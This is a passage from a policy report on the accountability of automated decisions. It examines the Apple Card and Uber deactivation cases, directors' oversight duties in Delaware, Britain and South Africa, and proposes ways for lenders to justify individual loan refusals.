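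The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) cleared the bank of unlawful discrimination. The regulator examined several thousand pages of records and used regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are otherwise alike, to analyse the decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and it found no policy of treating women differently.

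The regulator also asked Goldman to account for its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator of discrimination. Goldman identified the factors behind every decision, such as income, debts and missed payments, and the decisions appeared to be consistent with its credit policy. Spouses who shared a bank account often had different credit records. For example, only one of them might be named on the mortgage. If Goldman had explained this in November 2019, it might have settled some of the complaints.

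Goldman's customers received no such sentence. Regulation B does not require a lender to give reasons when it approves someone with a low limit, so the bank had no legal duty to explain many of the decisions that people complained about. It had also made customers wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms. The regulator criticised the wait and the lack of transparency, and attributed part of the problems to pressure to launch the card by a particular date.

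Goldman dropped the six-month wait within days of the complaints. It also looked again at the two couples' files and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. These increases don't fit easily with the bank's later explanations. If the original limits followed from the credit policy, either the policy also allowed much higher ones or the bank made exceptions for customers who attracted publicity, and the regulator did not say which.

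In June 2020 Apple and Goldman introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying off overdue balances, and approves them once they complete the steps. This recourse is unusually firm because the lender commits to approval in advance. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report. Nearly 5,000 had received a card, and nearly a third were on course for approval in the following weeks.

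The investigation has limits as a test of explanations. Comparing men and women with equivalent credit records cannot detect unfairness already in the records, and the regulator acknowledged that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination. The regulator also checked Goldman's reasons against the bank's policy, but did not report rerunning the model to see whether changing the factors Goldman cited would have changed the outcome. Goldman clearly could give coherent and lawful reasons for its decisions, but it is less certain that those reasons were complete.

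### Uber: deactivations without human involvement

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The decision is dated 17 August 2026, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, and the authority announced it four days later. The fine is the second-largest so far under the GDPR.

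The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator, CNIL, through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), dates the complaint to 2020, so the drivers waited about six years for a decision.

Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, such as needless detours or accepted trips that a driver did not mean to complete, and temporarily deactivated the accounts it flagged. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. While an account was inactive, the driver earned nothing through Uber. The authority found that Uber broke the prohibition in Article 22 because nobody at the company took part in these decisions. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated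 decisions, in breach of Article 13, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data.

Uber disputes much of this. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could challenge them. It also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year of the period and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. As PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out, the authority has not published its own total. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many drivers the violations affected, and the size of the fine does not indicate the number because the authority based it on Uber's turnover. The fine equals about 1.85% of the company's 2025 revenue,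 and the maximum is 4%.

The European Data Protection Board's summary of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that there is no final judgment yet. The findings are therefore still the Dutch authority's view, and a court may reduce or annul the fine.

Uber's main violation was that no person had looked at the deactivations. Better explanations could have dealt with the complaint about information, but they would not have made the deactivations lawful. Uber ran the software itself, so no vendor was withholding an explanation, and the authority did not fine it for being unable to work out why a particular driver had lost his account. A driver might have received an accurate message about his detours and still have had nobody to tell about the closed road that caused them.

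### Why the organisations failed to explain their decisions

People often blame secrecy when an organisation cannot explain an automated decision. It was the main obstacle only in Houston.

| | Secrecy | Lack of skill | Missing records | Poor communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | SAS withheld its method from the district and the teachers | The district never audited a score | The district never held the code or full data | Teachers got general descriptions |
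| Arkansas | Minor, since the lawyers obtained the rules | Senior staff knew of nobody who could explain the formula | The department lost the data behind the hours | The notice did not adequately say why hours fell |
| Apple Card | None towards the regulator | None found at the bank, but a service agent could not explain a limit | None found | Customers could not learn the reasons for their limits |
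| Uber | Not an issue in the published findings | Not an issue in the published findings | Not an issue in the published findings | Drivers got too little information |

Every case in the table involved poor communication, but the causes differed. Goldman had explanations for its decisions but did not pass them on, so it could improve matters with a web page and a faster appeal. The Arkansas department rewrote its notices after losing in court, but better wording could help only so much because its senior staff did not understand the formula.

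Access to the code would not have been enough for the Houston district to explain its scores, because it had never audited one and would have needed a statistician to make sense of the code. The Arkansas department had the full rules and still could not use them to explain a decision. An organisation that negotiates access to its vendor's model gains little unless it also has someone who can run the model and interpret the result.

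Missing records do the most lasting damage. A district can hire an expert, and a vendor can be required to show an expert its code. But after the Arkansas department lost the data it had used to set hours of care, no expert could recover its original reasons. The department could only collect new data and set the hours again.

None of these organisations failed because it used a neural network that nobody could follow. Arkansas used written rules, and Houston used a statistical model that SAS presumably understood. Goldman's was the only model that the regulator's report calls complex, and Goldman accounted for its decisions better than the others did. Four cases are far too few to show that complexity does not matter. But they fit the British survey, in which firms knew much less about systems they had bought than about those they had built, since the Arkansas department and the Houston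 district had bought theirs.

When two organisations share a decision, the person affected may not know which one to ask. On 7 October 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined Poste Italiane and Deutsche Bank over a loan application that passed between them. The authority ruled on their privacy notices and did not find that any decision was automated (Contestability, *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know*, 2026).

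### What case records leave out

Court files contain only disputes that led to legal action. If a lender finds and corrects an error when a customer first calls, the dispute never reaches a judge. Court cases therefore make organisations look worse at explaining themselves than they may usually be.

The people in the files are not typical either. In Arkansas, the seven recipients who sued in the state court said they had lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. About 100 people had come to Legal Aid within a year, most of them with large care needs and cuts of 20% to 60%. But the department's review suggests that about half of all recipients lost no hours. The department produced no figures on the size of the cuts, so the only detailed evidence comes from people who were hurt badly enough to seek help. The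 Apple Card investigation is more informative here because the regulator looked at nearly 400,000 applicants, whether or not they had complained.

Records also miss wrong decisions that nobody challenges. A Dutch survey reported by PPC Land found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Even when people do complain, penalties are rare, and Dutch regulators imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. Successful individual appeals may also leave little trace. Tech Policy Press notes that when someone regains her home care on appeal, the algorithm stays the same, and the next person has to fight the same error.

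Public bodies are probably overrepresented in these records. The Houston teachers relied on the Constitution's due process clause, which binds the state but not a private employer. *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), the AI Now Institute's report of a workshop on such lawsuits, covers Medicaid, teacher evaluation, criminal risk assessment and DNA analysis, and the government is usually the opponent in all four. A private company can more easily settle early and keep the terms confidential.

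An announced fine may not stand, either. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines. The Uber fine is now among those being contested. Settlements are final but leave the legal question open. Houston's teachers got what they wanted without a trial, so no court decided how much of SAS's method they would have had to see.

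## What boards answer for and what they can require

The lender automatically refuses the applicant who scored 0.70, and a member of staff may review her case if she complains. That reviewer follows rules set by the manager of the loan product, who reports to the head of credit risk, who reports to the board. The board approves how much risk the lender takes and, usually through a committee, the policy behind the 0.80 cutoff. It sees the applicant only as part of quarterly totals, which might be 40,000 applications, 12,000 refusals, 300 complaints and 15 reversals. A director cannot tell from these figures whether reversals are rare because the model is good or because reviewers rarely question it.

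The lender must explain its decision to the applicant and is liable if it breaks the law. Its directors answer for the arrangements that produced the decision, mostly to people other than the applicant, such as shareholders in Delaware and financial regulators in Britain. They are not liable to her merely because the company got her case wrong.

### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts decide much of what American directors owe their companies. *Caremark*, a 1996 case, concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. He also called a claim that directors failed to do this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff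 to win on.

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Under that ruling, directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. In both cases they must have known they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough.

Courts dismissed most such claims before trial, but one survived in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. A shareholder alleged that managers had received reports of contamination, but that the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk central to the business, and that managers' routine compliance with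 food regulations did not count as monitoring by the board. The case then settled, so no court decided whether the directors were liable.

A shareholder who sued the lender's directors over its refusals would have to show that:

- the lender broke the law, for example by sending false reasons, and lost money as a result;
- the board had no system for hearing about such breaches, or ignored clear warnings;
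- the directors knew that they were failing in their duty.

Suppose managers tell the board every year that the vendor has confirmed its reason codes are accurate, and the vendor is wrong. The directors would probably escape liability, because they had a reporting system and believed the reports they received. They would be more likely to be held liable if internal auditors had warned them that half the codes failed a test and the board's minutes showed no discussion of the warning for two years.

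Even a successful claim would not help the applicant, because the shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. A lawful refusal that nobody can explain would probably not support a claim, since Delaware's courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for bad business risks as opposed to breaches of the law. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe the same duty within their own areas, so the head of credit risk could also be a defendant. None of these cases concerned an automated decision about a person, so predicting that directors will be liable for such decisions means extending the courts' reasoning to a new subject.

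### Named managers in Britain

Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes a named person responsible for each main area of a financial firm. The FCA enforces it alongside the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, either regulator can fine or ban her, but it has to show that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

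Regulators have used these powers against a manager who relied too much on a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620, partly for not making sure TSB obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready. A head of credit risk who accepted a vendor's word about its reason codes could face a similar charge, although nobody has established how much checking would be reasonable for a model.

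In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to settle this by the end of the year. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted guidance on how far senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, says the request concerns the "level of assurance" that regulators expect from senior managers for harm caused by AI. The difference would matter to the lender, because a thorough report from an outside tester might give its head of credit risk enough assurance about the model but leave her unable to say why anyone scored 0.70.

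The committee also accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach. According to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026), the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England all rejected the charge and replied that existing rules already apply to AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) wrote for the Bank that the industry had specifically welcomed its approach, and that the Bank would build on its principles for models during 2026. Approval from banks is good evidence that they can work with the rules, but little evidence of whether the rules protect the people banks refuse.

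The FCA's David Geale has nevertheless said that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI to financial firms, quotes the phrase from the committee's report. Geale's remark confirms that the regime applies, but leaves unclear what a manager has to do to satisfy it.

On 6 July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, a review by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The review drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and made seven recommendations, including one to adapt regulation as systems become more autonomous. Freshfields reports that Mills did not recommend special rules for AI. But he warned that, without guidance, opaque decisions and models that drift over time could make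 it harder to identify who is responsible, or for senior managers to show that they were in control.

Mills also wrote that a useful answer is not enough "if the basis for it cannot be reconstructed". He expected human review to work only if reviewers have the right information and can question the output. He suggested that firms decide where a person must approve a decision, what that person should see and how they should record a disagreement. This is more demanding than having a clerk sign each refusal. But a review's recommendations do not bind firms. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October, but David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complained in November that they did little to clarify what regulators expect (Rundle, 2026).

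### The PRA's principles for models

The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23 and in effect since May 2024, sets more detailed expectations for British banks. It applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. It does not cover credit unions, insurers or finance companies that turn down applicants.

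Under SS1/23, the board sets limits on the model risk the bank will accept, including its tolerance for errors, and receives regular reports on whether the bank is keeping to them. Directors should challenge the outputs of the most important models and understand what these models can do, where they stop being reliable and what would happen if they performed badly. The bank must make a senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework.

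A bank remains responsible for all of this when it buys a model from a vendor. It has to satisfy itself that somebody has validated the model to the bank's own standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions suit its customers, and monitor the results using its own outcomes. But the PRA expects less documentation for a bought model. A bank's records of models it builds itself should let an independent expert understand them and reproduce their results, while its records of a vendor's model need only be detailed enough to validate how the bank uses it. A bank could therefore have good evidence that a bought model predicts repayment and still be unable to reproduce one applicant's result of 0.70.

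The PRA defines model risk by its consequences for the bank: losses, legal breaches and damage to its reputation. Its principles don't require a bank to justify refusing a particular customer, but they can help it do so, because a bank that follows them should know which model it used and who is responsible for it.

The principles have not made practices good at every bank either. In October 2025 the PRA told risk officers that some firms had rated AI models as low in complexity when their own policies required at least a medium rating. It also said in its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), that monitoring was too infrequent, and warned that even six months between checks may be too long for a model that adjusts itself.

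### American guidance and South Africa's code

American banks followed similar guidance, known as SR 11-7, for 15 years. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against breaches of law and unsafe practices.

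SR 26-2 accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but still calls it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The guidance excludes rule-based software with no underlying statistical theory, so it would not have covered a formula like the one Arkansas used to set hours of care. The PRA, by contrast, tells banks to consider applying its principles to complex rules that have a material effect on decisions.

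The new guidance also defines model risk more narrowly than the PRA does, as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A bank that wrongly refuses a few hundred small borrowers may lose very little money. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The regulators plan to ask for views on banks' use of AI, including the kinds that SR 26-2 leaves out.

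South Africa's King V code of corporate governance is addressed directly to boards, including those outside banking. *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) describes the code as calling for AI that is explainable and fair, with clear accountability for its effects and a way for people to override it. The code treats explainability as a value in itself, whereas SS1/23 treats it mainly as a factor in how risky a model is. But the code does not specify how a board would show that it could explain an individual refusal.

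Davison also reports a forensic specialist's warning that directors who rely on AI without critical thought could become personally liable under the Companies Act. South African law already bars directors from accepting information blindly, as a court held in a 1980 case. The prediction about AI is new, and it concerns directors who use AI to make the board's own decisions, rather than boards whose companies use a model to refuse borrowers.

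| Who might be liable | Who can take action | What they must show | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender | Applicants or regulators | A breach of data protection, credit or discrimination law | Established, including for automated decisions |
| A senior manager in Britain | The FCA or PRA | A breach in her area that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent | Established for reliance on an IT supplier; unclear what is reasonable for AI |
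| A director of a Delaware company | A shareholder, for the company | Harm to the company and a bad-faith failure of oversight | Duty established; liability over automated decisions only predicted |
| A director of a South African company | Usually the company | A breach of the director's duties that caused a loss | Duty established; liability for relying on AI only predicted |

### Whether a lender must understand its model

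At three roundtables the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, some participants rejected the idea that firms should have to understand how their models work. According to the Bank's February 2026 summary, several said that the usual way of validating models would stop working as generative AI and agents spread, and that tracing how inputs lead to outputs "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex models. They wanted firms to focus on testing and monitoring what a system does and setting limits on it.

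The participants have a good case. Nobody can follow the workings of a large neural network, and explanation methods can mislead. The PRA's slides show a test in which researchers knew the true order of importance of the features, many of which were correlated. Some methods ranked a feature second when it was really 35th or 36th. A rule that every lender must understand its model might only produce more charts of this kind. The participants also had an interest in the answer, because their firms would have to pay for a stricter standard.

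Other writers consider the question from the applicant's side. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can't support challenges to a decision perhaps should not automate it, and Górski wants a chain of argument from the facts and the rules to the refusal. In their view, a lender that can't justify refusing an applicant should not let a model do it.

Outcomes are hard to test for the loan refusal because the lender refuses everyone below 0.80, so it never finds out whether people at 0.70 would have repaid. It could look at how refused applicants fared with other lenders, though those who found another loan may not be typical. It could also approve some applicants at 0.70 at random. At the profits and losses in the earlier example, each of these loans loses 500 on average, so 200 of them would cost about 100,000. The lender would also harm some borrowers by giving them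 loans they could not repay. If 142 of the 200 repaid, the lender could be confident that the true repayment rate was between about 65% and 77%, which is below its 80% threshold.

That result would support refusing people at 0.70 in general, but it would not reveal a mistake about this applicant. Suppose that 3 of every 100 people at 0.70 have a large debt on file that isn't theirs, and that their correct score is 0.84. The group's repayment rate would then be 70.4% instead of 70%. That difference is too small to notice, even though 3 of every 100 people would have been refused a loan they should have had.

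Understanding the model would not reveal the mistake either. A lender could get all eight probabilities in the table without the formula, by running the model eight times. The table would show everything about how the model treats income, debt and missed payments, but not whether her debt was recorded correctly or whether 70% of people like her really repay.

The two positions are closer than they seem if the lender can justify a decision without describing the model's inner workings. It can justify this refusal if it has checked her data, has evidence that the score is reliable for people like her, can rerun the model on her case and can defend the threshold. A lender can meet these conditions with a neural network, and can fail to meet them even with a simple formula if the formula is secret. If the model has hundreds of features, the lender can't try every combination, but it can still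 correct her file and test each reason it gave her.

A lender that receives only a number and a list of factors cannot do this. It would have to get better access, use a model it can run, or have staff decide without the score. Leaving the decision to staff is not necessarily better for applicants, since loan officers make mistakes too. The objection to automating a decision that cannot be justified is strongest when the refusal does serious harm that is hard to undo, as with the Arkansas cuts to home care.

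### An inventory of decisions

A board that wants to meet this standard has to know which decisions its systems make. SS1/23 already expects banks to list their models, with each one's purpose, limits, validation results and responsible people. But one model may be used for several kinds of decision. A lender might use the same score to refuse loans, set interest rates and cut credit limits, and the relevant laws and possible harm would differ for each.

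The board could therefore ask for a list of decisions alongside the list of models. For the loan refusals, the entry would name the vendor, the manager responsible for the 0.80, the number of refusals and reversals each quarter, the law that requires reasons, and whether staff can rerun the model without asking the vendor. The last item is a yes-or-no answer, so a director without technical training can follow it up.

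Banks find even the simpler list difficult. The PRA found misrated models, and in a discussion held by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025), model risk managers from ten banks and building societies identified gaps in inventories, monitoring and validation after an early phase of experiments with AI. There is no evidence that a better list leads to better explanations, but without a better list, a board may not learn that the company is refusing people automatically until one of them complains.

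### Contract rights

The lender's contract with the vendor largely determines what the lender can find out about a refusal, so the board can require certain terms before anyone signs it.

| Term | What the lender can do with it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Records for each decision, including the model version and the reference applicants behind the reasons | Show how it reached a past refusal | Nobody can recover the basis for a decision, as in Arkansas |
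| A right to run the model on altered data | Correct an applicant's file and see whether the decision changes | The lender cannot check any score, as in Houston |
| Notice of changes, with old versions kept available | Test the version that refused her | A rerun shows only how the replacement would score her |
| Examination by an outside expert under a duty of confidence | Have somebody check the formula while it stays secret | The vendor's own tests are the only evidence |
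| Permission to disclose | Give the applicant, a court or a regulator what the law requires | A contract forbids an answer the lender knows, as with some American courts' agreements over a pretrial score |

The old versions should stay available for at least as long as an applicant can complain or sue. A vendor might reasonably charge for this, or limit the number of test runs to stop a customer from copying the model.

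Small lenders may not be able to get these terms. Even large firms at the Bank of England's roundtables found negotiations slow because AI suppliers did not always know what regulated firms need. Some expected the market to produce standard terms eventually, and several suggested that the Bank could bring firms and suppliers together to agree minimum standards. Some participants also thought changing suppliers would become harder once AI is built into a firm's main processes, which is a reason to ask for the rights at the start.

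No study compares lenders that have these rights with lenders that do not. Allegheny County, which commissioned its child-welfare algorithm from academics, could provide far more information than almost any other body that Brauneis and Goodman asked. One county is weak evidence, and it may have been unusually committed to openness in other ways.

### Independent validation

Validation means having somebody other than the developer check that a model works. The PRA expects validators to have enough expertise to criticise the model, a way to take their concerns to the board and no stake in whether the bank approves it. A vendor's test results do not meet this standard, because the vendor wants to sell the model.

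Validators usually examine a model's predictions, but a board that has to answer for refusals should have them examine the reasons as well. They can take a few hundred refused applicants, improve the features named in each refusal letter and see how often the score rises. Or they can look for approved applicants who match a refused one on every stated reason. In FinRegLab's study, such checks showed that some explanation tools gave reasons hardly better than random choices. This is fairly good evidence that validation can catch bad explanations, but it is unknown whether lenders then replace the tools or whether applicants benefit.

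Validation may also show that the lender does not need the complex model. The PRA suggests that simpler techniques are sometimes more appropriate, particularly where AI improves performance only slightly. It also advises firms to approve a fallback model in advance, in case the main one deteriorates suddenly. A lender could use the same fallback if its staff could not justify the main model's refusals.

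### Staff who can reverse a refusal

An applicant with a good complaint needs to reach somebody who can change the outcome. The reviewer should be able to see the original documents, rerun the model and approve the loan without asking the person who set the sales or loss targets. She also needs enough time to review each case. If a manager gives her four minutes per case, she will rarely be able to use her authority to overturn the model's decision.

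The board can check whether reviewers are right to overturn the model's refusals by tracking whether those applicants repay. Suppose reviewers approve 100 applicants whom the model refused, and 86 of them repay. Since the lender needs 80 to break even, the reviewers have probably found something the model missed. If only 65 repay, they are being too generous or too easily persuaded. The PRA already expects banks to analyse overrides of their models, and these loans would also give the lender some of the evidence it lacks on whether refused applicants would have repaid. But the reviewers will not have picked their cases at random, so the 86% repayment rate would not apply to everyone with the same score.

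Experiments give little reason to rely on reviewers alone. People often accept wrong recommendations, with or without an explanation, and no experiment has tested whether having the authority to reverse a decision makes them more careful. That authority does at least let the lender correct the mistakes that reviewers notice.

### Trials on sampled refusals

A board can find out directly whether the lender can answer for its decisions by making staff do it. Every quarter, internal auditors would pick 20 refused applicants at random. Staff would have five working days to justify each refusal without contacting the vendor, though they could use whatever records and test access the contract provides. For each applicant they would have to:

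1. reproduce the score from the data the lender held on the day;
2. show that changing the stated reasons changes the score as the letter implies;
3. correct one entry chosen by the auditors and report the new decision;
4. defend the refusal under the lender's policy and the law.

The auditors would mark the answers and report the failures to the board, including any refusal that staff now thought was wrong. At half a day per case, the exercise would take ten working days a quarter, which is a small burden for a bank but a noticeable one for a small lender.

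A sample of 20 cases is enough to find a common problem, but it can still miss a less common one. If staff can't justify 30% of refusals, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If they can't justify 10%, there is still about a 12% chance that the sample will include none. With 60 cases over three quarters, that chance falls to about 0.2%, provided the model and the procedures have stayed the same.

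Staff might prepare the files sampled for these trials more carefully than they handle ordinary applications, or write plausible reasons afterwards, which is why the second and third steps use the model and not just the argument. Sampling only refusals would miss people who got a loan on worse terms than they should have. Nobody has shown that such trials improve decisions or explanations, but they would give directors evidence they rarely have, about individual cases that neither the vendor nor the responsible manager has selected.

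### The file for the refused applicant

Staff would need a file like this one for the applicant in the loan example. The test loan figures are invented, and the others come from the model's eight results.

| Part of the file | Contents | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refused, with a score of 0.70 against a threshold of 0.80 | Lender |
| Data | Low income, high debt and one missed payment, with the source of each; she confirms the first two and disputes the third | Application form, credit bureau and applicant |
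| Model | The exact version, what it is meant to predict and its known limits | Vendor |
| Evidence for the score | 142 of 200 applicants with similar scores repaid their test loans | Lender |
| Reason for the threshold | A repaid loan earns 1,000 and a default costs 4,000, so the lender breaks even at 0.80 | Lender's credit policy |
| Tests on her case | 0.84 with low debt, 0.78 without the missed payment, 0.76 with a good income | Lender, using its right to run the model |
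| Reasons sent to her | High debt, then the missed payment; compared with an applicant with low debt who scored 0.90 | Vendor's software, checked by the lender |
| Legal check | Which features the model uses, and whether refusals and errors fall more heavily on any protected group | Lender and independent validator |
| Review | Who looked at the complaint, what she read, what she decided and why | Reviewer |
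| Still unknown | Why the training data led the algorithm to give debt so much weight | Perhaps nobody |

With this file, the lender could write to her that it refused the loan mainly because of her debts and would have approved it if they had been low. It could add that it has asked the bureau to investigate the missed payment, but that removing the missed payment would raise her score only to 0.78, so she should check the debt entry as well.

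The reviewer would still have to decide whether to approve the applicant. At 0.78 she would be close to the threshold, and the lender would expect to lose only 100 on the loan. If she has just signed a contract for a better-paid job, the reviewer could reasonably approve her. The file should then record that reason too, so that the next applicant with a similar contract gets the same treatment.
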